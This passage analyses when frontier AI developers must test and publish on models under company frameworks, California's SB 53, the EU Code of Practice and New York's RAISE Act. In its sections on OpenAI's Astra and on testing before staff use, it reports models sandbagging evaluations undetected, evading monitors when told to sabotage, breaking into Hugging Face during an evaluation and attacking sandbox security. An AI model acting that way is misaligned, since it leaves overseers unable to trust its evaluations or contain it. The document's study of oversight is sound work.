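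The rule covers only misalignment and automated research. If an internal model were far better at designing biological weapons but no riskier in those two areas, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish anything about it under this rule, even though the model would be more valuable to a thief.

Each Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" on the report's coverage date. This trigger is useful because how the company is using a model is easier to establish than how capable the model is. But the terms are open to interpretation. For example, Anthropic could say that research isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each experiment. It is also unclear whether such use starts the 30-day clock, because Anthropic mentions it only in the rule on what a Risk Report covers.

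If Anthropic deployed a model internally between two Risk Reports and the model falls within the later report's scope, it must also explain how it decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still appears reasonable. Both Risk Reports so far have covered internal models, which outsiders can't examine for themselves, but the policy doesn't require a review before internal use begins.

A 30-day deadline could also become too slow. At the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, a new generation of models might take only four weeks, so a company could have its next model before it had to publish its analysis of the last one.

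### The Astra determination

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a developer announcing a dangerous capability before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations that showed significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding. OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

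A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI didn't name the tests in its August statement, but on September 1 OpenAI described the evidence that settled the question:

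- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws.
- OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
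- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

The second test shows why high scores also need checking. A perfect result on old flaws might have come from memory, but Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that were still unknown.

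If a model reaches the Critical level, Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level.

On August 7, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI reported that by August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before it confirmed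 that Astra was Critical, and released the model on September 3.

On a literal reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of a Critical model until it had specified the Critical standard. OpenAI could reasonably reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had the necessary safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. But version 2 never set out what a Critical standard would contain, so OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them within the same few weeks.

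The early finding was still valuable because OpenAI used the 27 days between its first announcement and the release to strengthen its internal security as well as the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra models had to pass new alignment evaluations and go through an initial period of restricted use before the company made them more widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI also limited customers' access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

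### Testing before staff use a model

In a survey published in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether outside groups ran "pre-deployment" safety tests before or after broad internal deployment. One company answered that outsiders had completed all their tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks beforehand, but not all their other tests. Another answered that the outside tests came afterwards. Readers who see "pre-deployment" in a system card therefore can't assume that outsiders tested the model before employees began using it widely.

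One argument for testing first is that later monitoring may not catch everything. OpenAI monitors both Astra's written reasoning and its actions, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when evaluators pushed it to evade the monitors. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. In most of these tests, evaluators instructed the model to misbehave, and in others Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Early testing may have the same weakness as monitoring, because a model that can hide its abilities from a monitor might also hide them from an evaluator.

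Tests can also miss problems because they may not resemble real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an unreleased model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

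OpenAI took this as support for releasing models in stages. It is also a good reason to keep the first internal stage small, because a few users in a restricted setting can reveal failures that no benchmark contains while the company can still withdraw the model easily. Benchmarks are still worth running first, since they can find the known dangers before anyone has access.

Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that began with internal deployment would have applied too late. At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and didn't monitor every training run or other use involving tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it must monitor every use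 with tools.

This trigger uses a fixed comparison model, as does Anthropic's pledge on models better than Opus 4.5. It applies whether the company calls an activity training, testing or deployment. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

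OpenAI also turned the incident into a test that developers could run before giving a model to staff. It put models in a simulation with very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a later note on the system card, OpenAI cautioned that a model with no failures in such evaluations may still be unreliable elsewhere.

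OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protections against misuse and misalignment at release. A complete rule would also cover when the company gives an existing model more freedom, such as access to the systems that train its successor.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its employees start using it. Some laws now require reports on internal use, and OpenAI has begun letting outside groups work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If their access includes unreleased models, they could check whether OpenAI tested the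 models before its employees first used them.

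## From evaluation to publication: company promises and the laws of 2025 and 2026

A developer can run an evaluation and never publish the result. Most frameworks have separate rules for which releases to test and which to report on, and these rules cover different releases. California and the European Union have since added legal duties, but both leave companies a lot of room to decide which model changes trigger these duties.

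### What the companies promise to publish

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered deployment but promises to release results only for "major deployments", which it doesn't define. A new flagship model surely qualifies. An agent that only OpenAI's staff use hardly does, though it can be a covered deployment. A small distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable may not qualify either.

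For a major deployment, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each kind of capability it tracks, and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is past a High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

Anthropic has changed its promises about publication with each rewrite of its policy. In 2023, it promised model cards for "significant new models", although its fourfold rule could require tests on a model still in training. In 2024, it required an internal Capability Report after each comprehensive assessment but promised to publish only key information. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote on its Transparency Hub that it published a card or an addendum with each "new model family release". Read narrowly, that wouldn't cover an update within a family, though Anthropic published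 an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 that month. Its current policy sets deadlines for publishing but none for testing, which reverses the usual pattern.

Google DeepMind promises the least. The disclosure section of its current framework doesn't commit it to publishing anything about individual models. The company "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This aim doesn't apply if the company thinks its safeguards are good enough, because it would then consider the risk mitigated. In practice, Google DeepMind publishes much more, including model cards and detailed safety reports on its main Gemini models.

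| Developer and version | What it promises to test | What it promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Every covered deployment, including some internal agents | Results for "major deployments" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed condition | Risk Reports every three to six months; an analysis of any "significantly more capable" model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | New frontier models, then material changes | Nothing on individual models |
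| Meta, April 2026 | Frontier models during development, then significant changes | A preparedness report for new frontier models and some updates |
| Amazon, February 2025 | New frontier models and "major" updates | Safety information when it launches a frontier model |
| xAI, June 2026 | Frontier models at least once a year | No firm promise; it documents its results |

Amazon, for example, has to test a major update before customers get it, but its promise to publish applies only when it launches a frontier model.

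### California: a public report for a "substantially modified" model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a small update can take a model over the threshold. For example, if a model took 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and an update adds 3%, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model, even if the update barely improved it.

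A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise three things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
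- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow its own framework

A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets or information whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The law's definition of a catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law while falling below OpenAI's own threshold.

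SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains the law's main duties, requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each company therefore writes the definition that determines when it has to publish. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises developers to define the term in internal policy and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes as possible criteria.

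This is better than having no rule, because a large developer has to publish its definition and then follow it. But two developers could make the same change to similar models and only one of them would have to publish a report.

Smaller frontier developers have even more freedom. They must also publish a report on a substantially modified model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they never have to explain how they interpret "substantially modified."

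The law doesn't require any particular test either. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If that framework doesn't require a new assessment for an update, the developer could apparently publish a report that relies on old results.

SB 53 makes it harder to drop a trigger without explanation. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A large developer that removed a trigger from that framework without mentioning it, as OpenAI did with its doubling rule in 2025, would probably be breaking the law.

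The definitions may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The National Law Review expects the law's scope to evolve as a result. But "substantially modified" isn't among the terms the department must review.

### California's rules on internal use

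Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that gives a new model only to its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report, no matter how many employees use the model.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. The statute doesn't define "extensively".

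The developer must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months by default, but it can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information.

The quarterly summaries give the state regular information on models that the public may not know exist. But the company must summarise "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how often it assesses its internal models. A summary can also arrive almost three months after staff began using a model.

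### The European Union: more testing, mostly private reports

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers these models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must still show that it complies with the Act, but in some other way.

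The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code provides for two levels of testing:

1. **Lighter evaluations throughout a model's life.** These can be automated. The company chooses its own trigger points, which it can base on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model may use to answer, or which tools it has. The company has to describe and justify these points in its framework.
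2. **A full risk assessment.** The company must complete one before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

The Code's examples of what might undermine that case include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses and serious incidents. These examples cover many of the changes that a rule based on training compute would miss.

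The Code's wording also helps explain why recent frameworks resemble each other. Google DeepMind's rule on material changes and one of xAI's optional triggers follow it closely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for developers, also draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on when to update a report.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the company gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The deadlines are:

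- **New model:** by the time it goes on the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and files an interim report.
- **Deliberate change that undermines the earlier case:** the company must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. It then has five business days to send the update.
- **No such change:** at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable on the market.

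The company can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

To use that last exemption, a company compares its model with a "safe reference model", usually one that has been through the full process. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no other known difference that could make the new model more dangerous.

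Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this exemption also removes the need for independent outside evaluators and a published summary. Qualifying for it takes more than an overall judgement that one model is weaker than another. If Anthropic had relied on the exemption for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, it would have had to explain why the model's large lead over Mythos Preview on one part of a biology test didn't matter.

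The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive information. A company could therefore send regulators a detailed new report on an update without telling its users. In California, by contrast, the main document is public, but the law requires no specific test.

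### New York and the White House accord

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. One remaining difference is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. The amended New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't yet require any reports in early December 2026.

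The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines apply to companies rather than to particular models, but auditors could significantly affect which model changes trigger evaluations if they can see which updates a company decided not to test.

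### How companies combine their own policies with the law

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty. This gives companies a reason to separate what they must do from what they only hope to do.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said this Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be.

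The compliance framework covers some risks that the voluntary policy leaves out, including cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore has to summarise its assessments of cyberattack risk in its California reports.

Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, the company openly removed the last fixed testing intervals from its voluntary policy and gave its reasons. SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented the removal, because the intervals were in the voluntary document.

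The law still has some bearing on voluntary policies, because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A company that claimed to test every update but didn't could violate this rule, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's and the EU's requirements. In it, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The company uses a single Model Report to meet both sets of requirements and publishes details in system cards.

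OpenAI will update the report on a model covered by the EU Act if something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Every six months, it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, whereas the EU Code calls for an update that often unless an exemption applies. The Code exempts a model that hasn't changed, but OpenAI also exempts one that has changed if its capabilities haven't changed "materially". A long series of small improvements might therefore never lead to an update, although OpenAI does measure the change from the last update rather than from the last release.

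OpenAI also commits less firmly to the lighter evaluations. It says it "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

The biggest omission is a direct explanation of how OpenAI decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report under California's SB 53. OpenAI calls the document its framework under that law but never uses the phrase "substantially modified" in it. OpenAI could argue that its rule on updating Model Reports serves this purpose, but it applies that rule only to models covered by the EU Act.

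The legal document covers "harmful manipulation", one of the risks in the EU Code and a version of the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's approach to this risk is still exploratory, and the company prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. In version 3.1, it uses its two-part test for updates to decide whether it has made a "substantial modification", which is what California's reporting duty depends on. An update that doesn't meet both conditions might therefore not need a new public report, even on basics such as the model's intended uses.

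The GovAI team member who reviewed *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomed the use of a single document, because GovAI researchers had argued that separate ones were unnecessary. A single framework is easier to follow and exposes more of a company's promises to enforcement, but the company may then promise less. Google DeepMind's framework gives a regulator little to enforce on testing intervals or publication.

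### One update under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer fully tests a model in January, reports on it and releases it. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In April, the developer adds 9 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning, or 3% more. The model now solves 48% of difficult hacking challenges, up from 40%. It is still the company's best public model, and it doesn't seem close to any dangerous-capability threshold.

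The table shows what each company would owe under its own framework if this were its model, and what the laws would add.

| Rule | New test | Private filing | Public document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Only if the gain is "unexpectedly significant" or a threshold is plausibly within reach | None | Only if the update is a "major deployment" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None required | None | An analysis if the model is "significantly more capable"; otherwise the next Risk Report covers it |
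| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | General benchmarks; the full tests only if the gain is material and could undermine the case for accepting the risks | None | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | If the change is "significant" | None | A report if dangerous abilities have materially increased |
| California, SB 53 | None beyond the company's own framework | None | A transparency report if the company considers the model "substantially modified" |
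| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests at the company's trigger points; a full assessment if the gain undermines the earlier case | An updated report before release if the case is undermined; otherwise at the six-month deadline | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risks |

An eight-point gain is large enough to matter, but a company could dispute that it is material. If the company decides that it isn't, none of these rules requires a full round of dangerous-capability tests before the update is released, and the company can also avoid a new transparency report in California.

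Only two of the documents in the table don't depend on how the company describes the gain. One is Anthropic's next Risk Report, which must include every public model. The other is the six-month update for the EU, which is required because the model has changed and its higher score probably rules out the exemption for similarly safe models. That update isn't due if the company is about to release a better model. If the company isn't Anthropic, the public might never see an assessment of the April model.

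If the company gives the update only to its own staff, California no longer requires a public report, but the company has to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI would need to test the internal update if it were part of an agent that substantially advanced the frontier, but an eight-point gain probably wouldn't do that.

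### Penalties and disputes

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required report, making a misleading statement or not following its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but the statute's civil penalties don't apply to them.

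The EU can go much further, fining a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No enforcement action or formal complaint appears to have depended on whether a model was "substantially modified" or had changed "materially". The closest public dispute came before the new duties took effect and concerned a new model rather than an update. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had apparently promised to the US government and at international summits.

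Google had named that release Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. If an experimental version doesn't count as a release, a company can offer a model to the public for weeks before its promise to publish applies. SB 53 makes this harder because it counts making a frontier model available to outsiders as deployment, whatever the company calls it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might still argue that a public preview is a form of evaluation.

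The law is harder to enforce for updates than for new models. The Attorney General would have to show that a change met the company's description of a substantial modification, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Cases may be most likely to come from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General. They are also most likely to know whether an update was tested and what the results were.
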